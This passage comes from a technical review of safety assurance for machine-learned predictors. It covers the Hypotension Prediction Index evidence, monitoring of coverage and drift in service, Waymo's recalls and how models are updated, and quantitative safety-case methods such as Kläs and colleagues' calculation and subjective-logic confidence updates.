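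- **The index sorts patients better.** Davies and colleagues calculated a net improvement over current pressure of 7.6% when false alarms and missed events count equally, and 45% when they gave ten times as much weight to patients who stayed well. The larger figure needs a medical justification, because a missed event may do more harm than a false alarm.

Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) report in *CON* that an erratum retracted the main conclusion of one validation study. They want the index revalidated or completely redeveloped, and say it should have to beat a free pressure alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg.

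The main known change to the algorithm, an adjustable definition of hypotension, does not correct how the original training cases were chosen. In 2023 Edwards submitted a version to the FDA that lets clinicians replace the 65 mmHg threshold with one of six others from 55 to 85 mmHg. According to Innolitics, the evidence for this version was a check of the algorithm and a usability study.

A better predictor may be possible. Jia (2026), in *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag*, trained a model on blood pressure, other monitor readings and drug doses, and tested it on 525 operations. Its AUC for predicting hypotension within five minutes was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for a simple model based on current pressure and its trend. Adding detailed brain-wave data made no difference.

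### Less time at low pressure, but no proven reduction in complications

A warning with ordinary accuracy can still be useful, because it may make staff act sooner. Trials have to test whether patients spend less time with low blood pressure and whether fewer of them are harmed.

Using the index probably reduces the time patients spend with hypotension. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a trial in which the median time was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. Another trial, with 214 patients, found no difference, perhaps because staff acted on only about half of the alarms. In *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients and found an average reduction of about 20 minutes. They rate this result at high risk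 of bias because staff knew which patients had the index and were treating blood pressure, the same quantity the trials measured.

The same analysis found no clear reduction in harm. An odds ratio below 1 favors the index.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.85 | 0.64 to 1.13 |
| Any complication | 1.10 | 0.83 to 1.46 |
| Death | 0.96 | 0.32 to 2.83 |

The intervals are too wide to rule out a useful benefit or some harm. Extra treatment also has its own risks. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a trial with 99 patients. The group with the index had less hypotension but more high blood pressure, and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

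Another weakness is that the comparison groups received usual care or an established treatment plan. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues describe none that had a pressure alarm at about 72 mmHg with the same treatment instructions. The trials therefore tested earlier alarms, instructions and extra attention together. Even if the whole 20-minute reduction is real, a plain pressure alarm might have achieved it.

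A trial of 1,598 patients tested a plain alarm, with a visual alert and a pager message, and found no reduction in hypotension. But as Wijeysundera and colleagues note, that alarm went off only after blood pressure was low, so the trial provides little evidence about alarms that go off earlier.

### When a correct warning looks false

Suppose a monitor warns about 100 patients, 50 of whom would become hypotensive under usual care. It misses another 10 hypotensive events. Staff respond to the warnings and prevent 30 of the 50 events.

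| | If staff ignore the warnings | If staff prevent 30 events |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by hypotension | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Hypotensive events predicted | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but it looks worse where staff use it well. A hospital that used these figures to compare two departments could remove the monitor from the one where it prevents more harm.

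Davies and colleagues rightly say that treatment of this kind makes the index look less accurate than it is. But this probably doesn't explain why the index failed to outperform current pressure, because the two alarms usually go off together and treatment would then make both look less accurate.

Their records did not show when staff gave treatment, so they assumed that staff had intervened if the pressure was below 75 mmHg and rose by more than 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or more than 8 mmHg in two minutes. Rellum and colleagues used a similar rule. Such rules miss treatments that work slowly, so the warnings before those treatments count as false alarms. They can also count a natural recovery as treatment, which removes a false alarm from the total. This is another way of selecting cases by what happened later, so the results need checking under different rules. Davies and colleagues did this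 and got similar results, even when they made no adjustment for treatment.

### Study designs that allow for treatment

Rellum and colleagues' study amounted to silent running, because staff could not see the index, so it could not influence treatment. They could still see and treat the blood pressure, so the results show how often hypotension follows a warning under usual care. This is the right baseline for a device meant to improve that care. Such a study should also record the time and dose of every relevant drug, so that nobody has to guess from the blood pressure curve when patients were treated.

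Silent running can't show whether a warning helps, but researchers can test this by having the software decide at random whether to show the warning each time the score reaches 85. Suppose hypotension follows 250 of 500 hidden warnings and 150 of 500 shown ones. Judging by the hidden warnings, the monitor is right 50% of the time under usual care. The difference between the two groups means that showing the warning prevents about 20 events per 100 warnings, with a margin of about 6 either way if the warnings are independent.

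Ordinary pressure alarms should stay on throughout, and staff need to know that the absence of a warning doesn't mean the patient is safe. Warnings in the same patient are not fully independent, because staff who have just seen one may watch more closely for the next hour, which would make the measured benefit too small. Randomizing whole operations reduces this problem and is necessary for outcomes such as kidney injury, which no single warning determines.

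The most informative trial would compare the index, a pressure alarm at 72 mmHg with a 40-second delay, and usual care. Both alarm groups would follow the same treatment instructions, so the difference in their outcomes would show what the learned model adds. Comparing them with usual care would show whether early alarms help at all.

Such a trial would have to be large. If kidney injury affected 12% of patients in one group and 10% in another, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The combined analysis of kidney injury had 1,310 patients in total.

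### When the pressure sensor changes

Until June 2021, US hospitals could use the index only with an arterial catheter. The FDA then cleared it for a finger cuff, as Bryant (2021) reported in *FDA OKs Edwards HPI software with noninvasive Acumen IQ cuff*. Within each beat, the cuff's waveform has a very different shape from the catheter's, but the index uses the same 23 features for both. Mukkamala and colleagues see this as a further sign that the index depends mainly on mean pressure.

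In Davies and colleagues' forward analysis, the index seemed about as accurate with a finger cuff (AUC 0.917 five minutes ahead, 812 patients) as with a catheter (0.923, 1,210 patients). But in each group, the same sensor supplied the data for both the prediction and the outcome. If a cuff reads 8 mmHg too high, a true pressure of 60 appears as 68. The record then shows no hypotension, and the index may give no warning, which the analysis would count as correct. A better test would fit both sensors to the same patients and compare the cuff-based warnings with the arterial pressure measured by the catheter.

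Ordinary arm cuffs create a different problem, which Jia examined in records from 455 operations. The monitor sent a pressure reading every two seconds, but the cuff inflated only about every two and a half minutes, and in between the monitor repeated the last result. Of the 1.29 million recorded readings, only 14,019 (about 1%) were new measurements.

Repeated readings can mislead a validation study by making the sample look about 90 times larger than it is. They can also make a single low measurement look like two minutes of hypotension. A rule that predicts no change seems extremely accurate, because most readings are copies of the one before.

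One common type of brain-wave monitor sends a test current through its electrodes about every ten minutes. After standard filtering, the test can look like a flat brain signal, which is a sign of very deep anesthesia. Jia found about 25,000 half-minute periods in which the processed signal seemed partly flat but the monitor reported no flat signal. Removing the test current before filtering eliminated about 98% of these conflicts and kept about 99% of the periods of real deep suppression. A model trained on the uncorrected data would have learned partly to predict the monitor's test schedule.

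Jia also tested whether a lower limit for the next half minute's blood pressure stayed reliable when conditions changed. The pressure was supposed to fall below the limit, which counts as a miss, 5% of the time. Standard conformal prediction, calibrated during the steady part of anesthesia, had a miss rate of 5.1% over whole operations across 524 patients. Misses were more frequent among the 65 patients who were at least 65 years old and had an arm cuff, especially while anesthesia was starting or wearing off. The table shows the miss rate for these patients and the average distance between the forecast and the lower limit.

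| Method | Steady anesthesia | Start and end of anesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 6.8%, 10 mmHg | 9.9%, 14 mmHg |
| Adjusted for age and sensor groups | 4.5%, 11 mmHg | 7.1%, 17 mmHg |
| Separate age and sensor limits, with reweighting | 1.6%, 16 mmHg | 3.0%, 24 mmHg |
| Continuous adjustment after each result | 5.1%, 11 mmHg | 7.6%, 16 mmHg |

Only the third method stayed below 5% in both phases, and its limits may be too cautious to use. With a margin of 24 mmHg, a forecast of 85 gives a lower limit of 61, so an alarm based on that limit would sound for many patients with normal pressure. The other methods have narrower margins but miss too often at the start and end of anesthesia, when pressure changes quickly.

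The blood pressure results come from one South Korean hospital and could differ for other monitors and patients. The records also lack the times of drug injections, surgical incisions and blood loss. Some pressures may therefore have stayed above the limit only because an anesthetist had already treated the patient.

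## Watching the system in service and changing the model

In a hospital with older patients or different monitors, the true blood pressure could more often fall outside the limits that Jia tested. The only way to find out is to keep checking the predictor while it is in use. How well that works depends on how soon the true value becomes known.

### What operators can monitor

| True value arrives | Example | Possible check | What it misses |
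|---|---|---|---|
| Within seconds or minutes | Glucose, position of another car | Coverage | Sensor errors that affect both the forecast and the check |
| Hours or days later | Butane measured in a laboratory | Size and direction of each error | Upsets between samples |
| Never | Whether a pedestrian would have stepped out if the car had not slowed | Unfamiliar inputs, disagreement between models | Familiar inputs whose meaning has changed, mistakes the models share |

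An insulin pump can compare each 30-minute forecast with the sensor reading half an hour later, which gives 288 comparisons a day. But if the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high all day, the forecasts and the later readings are both too high, and coverage looks normal. The pump's actions also affect the result. Suppose it forecasts 65 mg/dL and suspends insulin, and glucose falls only to 85. The software may log a miss even if 65 was the right forecast for the insulin rate when the forecast was made. The software should therefore record the pump's action with each forecast, so that engineers can separately check the cases in which the pump did not change the insulin rate.

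Laboratory results also contain errors. If a soft sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points of butane, its 90% interval is ±0.49. Laboratory errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points increase the standard deviation of the difference between the sensor and laboratory values to 0.36, so only about 83% of laboratory results fall inside the interval even when it is correct. Engineers can avoid a false alarm by setting the expected coverage from earlier laboratory results. They should also take some samples during upsets, because a sample taken at eight every morning mostly tests the sensor during steady running.

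When the true value never becomes available, an alarm can still compare each input with the training data or compare the outputs of two models, but neither method measures coverage. An input alarm may sound for an unfamiliar but harmless input, and may stay silent when the underlying process has changed but every reading is still in its usual range. A disagreement alarm fails when both models have learned the same mistake, as Namazi and Shakeri's glucose forecasters did. These alarms are useful for triggering a switch to a fallback, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the predictions are right.

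### A coverage check and its false alarms

Suppose a 90% interval has made 200 predictions and missed 31 times. The expected number of misses is 200 × 0.1 = 20. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2,

so 31 is 2.6 standard deviations too many. A correct interval would do this badly about once in 100 checks. That seems rare, but a glucose predictor completes 200 predictions in under 17 hours. A year has about 525 such checks, and about five of them would give a false alarm for each patient.

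Correlated errors make false alarms much more common. Two 30-minute forecasts made five minutes apart share 25 minutes of the same future, so an unexpected snack can spoil both. Take the earlier example in which misses make up 10% of cases but the chance of another miss right after one is 80%. The chance of a miss after a success must then be 2.2%, and the correlation r between neighboring cases is the difference, 0.78. If the correlation fades steadily with time, the variance of the number of misses grows by a factor of

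(1 + r)/(1 − r) = 8.

The 200 predictions carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, so the standard deviation of the number of misses rises from 4.2 to 12. That puts 31 misses 0.9 standard deviations above the average, and a correct interval would produce at least that many in roughly one check in six.

To correct for this, engineers can estimate r from the data they used to test the interval and then raise the alarm threshold. In this example, a threshold set 2.6 standard deviations above the average rises from 31 misses to 51. If they don't trust the formula, they can count misses per day and measure how much the daily count varies, which works if one day's errors are only weakly related to the next day's.

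The correction makes the alarm slower. If coverage falls from 90% to 80%, the average number of misses reaches the uncorrected threshold after about 60 predictions and the corrected one after about 490, which takes 41 hours with glucose readings. A patient could be harmed in that time. The monitor therefore needs a second alarm for long runs of misses in the dangerous direction, with a threshold based on how many the patient or process can tolerate.

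### Why soft sensors drift

The relation that a soft sensor has learned between instrument readings and butane content can change as the plant ages. Fouling, the build-up of deposits, can insulate a thermometer or slow heat transfer, so the same temperature reading corresponds to a different composition. This usually happens gradually, but a change of feed can have the same effect within hours, because other light components in the new gasoline also affect the boiling temperature.

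Even a correct repair to an instrument can introduce an error into the model's estimate. Suppose a thermometer read 1.5 °C too low throughout the training period, and the model lowers its butane estimate by 0.2 percentage points for each extra degree. When a technician recalibrates the thermometer, the estimate drops by 0.3 points although nothing in the column has changed. An estimate that is too low is the dangerous error for this column. Maintenance staff need to know which instruments feed the soft sensor, and engineers should check the estimate after any work on those instruments.

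Counting misses is a slow way to find such a drift because it discards the size and direction of the errors. A cumulative sum keeps both. After each laboratory result, the software calculates

S = max(0, previous S + error/σ − 0.5),

where the error is measured minus estimated butane, and sounds an alarm when S exceeds 5. If σ is 0.3, the recalibration shifts the errors by one standard deviation. The sum then takes about 10 results on average to raise the alarm, while the coverage check would need about 23. With one result a day, that is a difference of nearly two weeks. With independent errors and no drift, the sum gives a false alarm about once in 930 results, and correlated errors again make this more frequent.

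Many soft sensors correct themselves using new laboratory results. Some add part of the latest difference between the laboratory result and the estimate to every later estimate. Others refit the model to the most recent results. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History*, the 2017 study of the butane column, compared several models of this second kind on two measured datasets and one simulated one. Models fitted to small windows of recent data gave the lowest errors on two of the three, so including older data can make estimates less accurate when the process keeps changing.

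A model refitted on a short window of recent data can be unsafe even if its average error is low. After three quiet weeks, the window may contain no upsets, so the model has no recent example to learn from when the next one starts. Self-correction can also hide a fault, because the estimate stays accurate while deposits build up and the correction grows. The software should sound an alarm when the total correction passes a limit. ISO/IEC TR 5469 doesn't allow a soft sensor in a level controller to keep learning in operation, so a plant that follows it would need someone to test and approve each refit.

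### Waymo's recalls

Public records describe faults in service in more detail for robotaxis than for most plants or medical devices. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, files a report with the US regulator NHTSA for each safety recall, giving its own account of what went wrong. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
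|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of a towed pickup's motion | Software update |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving, then a software update |
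| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle on 11 December 2023, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup at low relative speed, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt. The report says the software "may have incorrectly predicted" the pickup's motion, but Waymo said in a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had. As the second collision shows, the cars in a fleet, unlike human drivers, all run the same software, so a situation that causes one to fail will probably cause the next to fail too.

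In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a rule about not blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off.

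The old rule and the new predictor may each have passed their own tests, but the fault appeared only when they worked together. So Waymo could have found it before release only by testing the new predictor inside the whole driving system, in scenarios that included stopped school buses.

Waymo finished deploying the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September. Engineers found the behavior in October, and Waymo fixed the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its monitoring found the first event, but outsiders noticed the pattern too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. Austin wrote to Waymo, citing 19 incidents and asking it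 to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, then asked whether the company had done so. The recall report lists no such restriction.

**Floods.** Waymo acted faster in April 2026, after an empty car detected water that might be too deep on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that Waymo restricted driving the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In this case the car had recognized the danger but responded wrongly.

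**Construction zones and closed lanes.** Waymo began public freeway rides in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognize the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

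The problem came back in the fall. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall report on eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off lane on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

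The other November recall did follow a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed that update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the school-bus update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the fix.

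This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. The fault was active for about two months before the fix, and the period after it could be several times as long. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 40 in the next 35 school weeks. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 3.8 to 1.1. A growing fleet would also tend to raise the number of incidents after the fix. NHTSA's notice gives no counts, so nobody can calculate the actual rates yet.

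The update may have fixed the fault it targeted and left others. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, NTSB, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Retraining the predictor would not prevent the worker's mistake. The car should have been able to remain stopped when its cameras contradicted the answer, or the company could have required a second person to confirm it. NHTSA has included the causes of the later incidents in its inquiry, which is sensible because several faults could produce the same violation.

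### Setting the incidents against exposure

The recall reports give the number of cars but not the miles they drove or how many school buses and closed lanes they encountered. The eight closed-lane events in the fall occurred over 37 days among 4,488 cars, or about one per 21,000 vehicle-days, but many of those cars may never have used a freeway. The useful figure is events per closure encountered. Eight events in 1,000 closures would be a serious failure rate, while eight in 100,000 might compare well with human drivers.

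Fleet growth also affects the number of incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covered 672 vehicles in June 2024, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 in May 2025. The number of vehicles covered rose about tenfold from the first recall in the table to the last. If the failure rate per mile and the mileage per car had stayed the same, Waymo would have had about ten times as many incidents.

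The incidents also come in clusters, so the simple counting rules don't apply. The 13 construction-zone events in the spring happened on only three days. In the fall, there were eight events in 37 days, then three in the next three days, after the 6 November update. Those three cars apparently entered the same construction zone, so they count as roughly one event, which is unremarkable for three days. Counting them as independent would suggest that the update made things worse, because the earlier rate predicts 0.65 events in three days and only a 3% chance of three or more. Even one event shows that the update had not solved the problem.

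Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. This could be true despite these recalls, because a crash rate averages over all driving, most of it far from school buses and roadworks. Average coverage can hide failures in the same way. Human drivers make these mistakes too. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fair comparison would need to measure how often human drivers and Waymo cars pass stopped buses on the same streets.

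None of the reports on the towed pickup, school buses, floods or spring construction zones mentions an uncertainty estimate. By Waymo's account, prediction played a part in the pickup and school bus cases, but it is unknown whether the software made a wrong prediction with high confidence or gave a suitable warning that the planner did not use. The first fault would require better training data or wider prediction intervals, and the second would require a change in how the car acts. Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it as not reported in all four reports, although the defect descriptions explain some of what happened. An assessor should ask for the logs, including the probability that the car assigned to each outcome in the seconds before the event.

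### Changing the model

A new version of a predictor can introduce new errors as well as fix old ones, as happened with the August 2025 release. The steps below apply to soft sensors and glucose forecasters as well as cars.

1. **Trigger.** Before release, the team writes down what will start a review, such as 51 misses in 200 predictions, a long run of dangerous misses or a single event of a named kind. A new sensor, feed or patient group should also start one, without waiting for misses. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, list such triggers among the subjects on which the FDA sought advice in 2025.

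2. **Temporary restriction.** The system leaves the conditions in which it failed, as Waymo's cars did after the flood, or returns to conventional control. Engineers should prepare and test these restrictions in advance, because it may take weeks to find the cause. They should lift a restriction only when they have evidence about the whole hazard. Waymo's April measures dealt with ramp closures in Phoenix, and the next cars got in between cones.

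3. **Retraining.** Engineers first establish whether the predictor is at fault, since the remedy may be a different rule in the controller. If they do retrain it, they should keep old examples of rare conditions, or a model retrained on a quiet summer may get worse in winter. Data from service also reflect the current controller's actions, so a glucose model retrained on them can get the effect of insulin wrong.

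4. **Repeated tests.** The new version goes through all the earlier tests, including those in the loop, and not just the cases that prompted the change. As in silent running, engineers should examine every case in which the old and new versions lead to different actions. The old version's years of safe operation count only as far as the team can show that the change didn't affect the relevant behavior. If it can't, n in the 3/n rule starts again from zero.

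5. **Fresh calibration data.** The old prediction intervals describe the old model's errors, so the new model needs its own. At one laboratory result a day, collecting 99 errors takes about 14 weeks. Running the new model on stored cases held back from training is faster, but those cases came from the old model's control of the plant, so the team has to check coverage again once the new one takes over.

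6. **Staged release.** A few cars, patients or production lines get the new version first. If it fails dangerously once in 2,000 relevant encounters, the first stage needs about 6,000 such encounters for a 95% chance of at least one failure. A stage measured in days or miles can end without enough of them. A car released during the school holidays, for example, might drive a long way without meeting a single stopped school bus. For a medical device, the update also has to stay within its change control plan or get a new clearance.

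7. **Rollback.** The team keeps the old model together with its intervals, settings and maps, and practices switching back. The condition for doing so should be stricter in the first weeks than the normal trigger, because the old version is usually the safer choice while nobody understands a new fault. That stops being true if something else has changed in the meantime. After a sensor replacement, the old model may be wrong about every reading, and the system should use its fallback instead.

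## Building and judging the safety argument

After each update, someone has to decide whether the system is still safe enough to use. Test results, operating limits and monitoring logs each provide only part of the information needed for that decision. A safety case connects them by dividing one overall claim into smaller claims, each with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough.

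*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers an example top-level claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle. To use this claim, a developer has to state the operating range, set a numerical limit for unacceptable risk and recheck the claim after every update. The template in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* replaces "acceptably safe" with a list of safety requirements. The developer must then argue that the list is complete, because a system can meet every listed requirement and still be unsafe if the list omits a hazard.

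*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues that each step of the argument should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. "The intervals covered 90% of test cases, so they will cover 90% in operation" is not deductive. It needs the further claim that operation resembles the test data, and the developer must give evidence for that claim too. The rule suits learned predictors because it makes developers state the assumption most likely to fail.

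A manufacturer can build its safety case on its suppliers' safety cases, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes. A pump maker could take the accuracy of a glucose sensor from the sensor maker's case, but it should first check that the sensor was tested with rapidly falling glucose.

### An insulin pump and its weakest link

A hypothetical insulin pump uses a learned model to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. It subtracts a margin from each forecast to get a lower limit, and cuts insulin when that limit is below 70 mg/dL. The top claim of its safety argument is that wrong forecasts cause at most one severe low per 100 users per year among adults with type 1 diabetes who use a named glucose sensor. In the earlier calculation, that rate corresponded to one forecast in 10,000 being dangerously too high.

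| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The records cover the intended users | Number of patients and of lows, by age, treatment and activity |
| Predictor | The forecast responds correctly to insulin | Tests that change the insulin rate and compare the forecast with what glucose does |
| Uncertainty estimate | Glucose falls below the lower limit at most once in 10,000 forecasts | Coverage near 70 mg/dL in new patients, with the pump in control |
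| Response to uncertainty | Cutting insulin at the lower limit prevents a severe low | Simulated and clinical tests that include insulin already in the body |
| Monitoring | The maker learns of worsening forecasts in time to act | Alarm tests with deliberately added faults |

The claim about the uncertainty estimate is the weakest part of the argument. For Tan and McBeth's best model, stated and observed coverage at 30 minutes differed by an average of 3 percentage points, 300 times the permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Their open-loop test also gave no coverage figure for new patients or for low glucose.

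The 3/n rule requires about 30,000 independent trials without a miss to test the coverage claim. If all the forecasts in a day succeed or fail together, the test needs 30,000 patient-days, such as 300 patients for 100 days each. The claim about the predictor may also be false, since most of Namazi and Shakeri's forecasters got the effect of insulin wrong. But a team can find that fault in simulation before treating anyone, without the large trial that the coverage claim needs.

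### Combining test results with run-time warnings

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues observe that numerical safety arguments usually rely on test failure rates alone. They propose a single calculation that also includes run-time uncertainty estimates, use outside the operating range and mistakes in the test data. A network always gives the same answer for the same image, so the probability in this calculation describes how often a car meets an image the network gets wrong.

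One example is a detector that decides whether a camera image contains a stop sign. It fails dangerously when it overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The developer must show with 99.99% confidence that this happens in at most 0.2% of images that contain a stop sign. If only the test result mattered, the detector could have up to 148 dangerous failures in 100,000 test images of stop signs.

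The fuller requirement is

p(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g) ≤ 0.002.

Here p is the upper bound on the share of signs that the detector overlooks in tests. The other terms are:

- **o, the share of use outside the operating range.** The range is public streets in Germany, and o is 0.0005. The calculation assumes that the detector always fails outside the range, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything that might occur there.
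- **d, the share of overlooked signs for which the detector gives a warning.** In the example it warns about 85 of roughly 200, and the 99.99% lower bound on that share is 0.30.
- **g, the share of out-of-range use that the car recognizes.** Half of this use is driving abroad, and GPS recognizes 99% of that, so g is 0.495.

Solving for p gives a limit of 0.0025. People may have labeled up to 0.1% of the test images wrongly, and in the worst case each wrong label hides an overlooked sign. Subtracting this leaves 0.0015, which allows about 105 overlooked signs in a test of 100,000 images. Without credit for the run-time measures (the warnings and the GPS check), the limit would be 0.0005, which allows about 24 overlooked signs, less than a quarter as many.

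Kläs and colleagues recommend using software that looks for unfamiliar inputs of any kind, but they give it no numerical credit. Its detection rate is unknown because no dataset represents everything unfamiliar. They also want an argument that the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, separate from meeting the numerical target, since a developer could meet a lenient target while leaving out an improvement it could easily make.

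### How deployment can break the calculation

The 99.99% confidence level assumes that the test images are independent. In the earlier stop-sign example, a car takes about 53 images of each sign, so 100,000 images might show only 1,900 signs. If all the images of a sign succeed or fail together, even a test without failures would give an upper bound of 0.0049, more than twice the target.

The share of use outside the operating range also grows as streets and signs change. Even with the GPS check, a perfect detector would miss the target once that share reached 0.4%. Kläs and colleagues therefore treat the share as a function of time, so the safety claim in effect holds only for a limited period.

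The warnings may work less well on new kinds of failure. The 30% figure comes from failures in the test data, and the detector might make high-confidence errors on a redesigned sign. If the warnings caught no failures, a detector at the 0.0025 limit would fail dangerously in 0.275% of images instead of 0.2%. The calculation also doesn't cover what happens after a warning, so the developer has to show elsewhere that the car then slows or stops in time.

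### Weighting failures by operating conditions

The stop-sign calculation requires the mix of test images to match what the car will encounter. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* instead divides the possible inputs into many small cells and weights each cell's failure rate by how often inputs fall in that cell during use. This is the sum used earlier for different kinds of pedestrian encounter, but with much finer categories. To estimate the failure rate in a cell, the software generates many slightly different inputs and counts the wrong answers.

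This lets a team recalculate the result when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a glucose forecast is dangerously high once in 10,000 forecasts at rest and once in 500 after exercise. If 5% of forecasts follow exercise, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. With the same predictor, the rate is nearly 4 in 10,000 for a more active group in which 15% of forecasts follow exercise.

In a small artificial problem with 62,500 cells, the average failure rate was 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% when cells were weighted by how common their inputs were. The weighted rate was higher because the classifier failed mostly on common inputs. The error on ordinary test data was 1.8%. The published 97.5% upper bound is almost identical to the weighted estimate, but the paper's formula would give 0.88% with the variance printed beside the bound, so an assessor should recalculate the bound before relying on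 it.

The method assumes that future conditions will occur in the same proportions as in the recorded data. More seriously, in cells without any data, the software uses the classifier's own majority answer as the correct one, so a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there. The team also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs. The estimates stabilized as the sample grew, but this does not show that they match the failure rate in later use.

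Weighting the test failures suits a change in the mix of known conditions, while the allowance in Kläs and colleagues' calculation covers conditions that nobody tested. A developer can use both by weighting the failures first and then adding the allowance.

### Updating confidence during operation

Driving conditions can change after a manufacturer signs a car's safety case. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, propose recalculating confidence when they do. In their example, the hazard is a self-parking car hitting a pedestrian. They trace it to conditions such as fog, poor light and speed, which they represent in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. Other variables describe the training data, the model's own uncertainty and the quality of testing. Experts set the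 initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. When the car detects rain, the software enters it in the network and calculates a new confidence score.

The method was tested in a driving simulator with changing weather. It produced confidence scores, but these were not compared with how often the object detector failed, so a score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% chance of safe operation. The measure of data completeness is also doubtful. It is the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a thousand near-copies of one relevant scene would score 100%. The method is more convincing as a way to identify which conditions the car should monitor.

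Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

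Nine successes and one failure give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 900 successes and 100 failures, the success rate is the same, but uncertainty falls to 0.002.

They tested this on a detector for traffic cones in a simulated construction zone. In earlier tests the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. They added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data. During the drive, the software checks ten images at a time and counts an image as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. It combines the results with the earlier opinion, and any failure also moves some belief directly to disbelief. This deliberately departs from ordinary probability so that confidence falls at once after a failure and recovers slowly.

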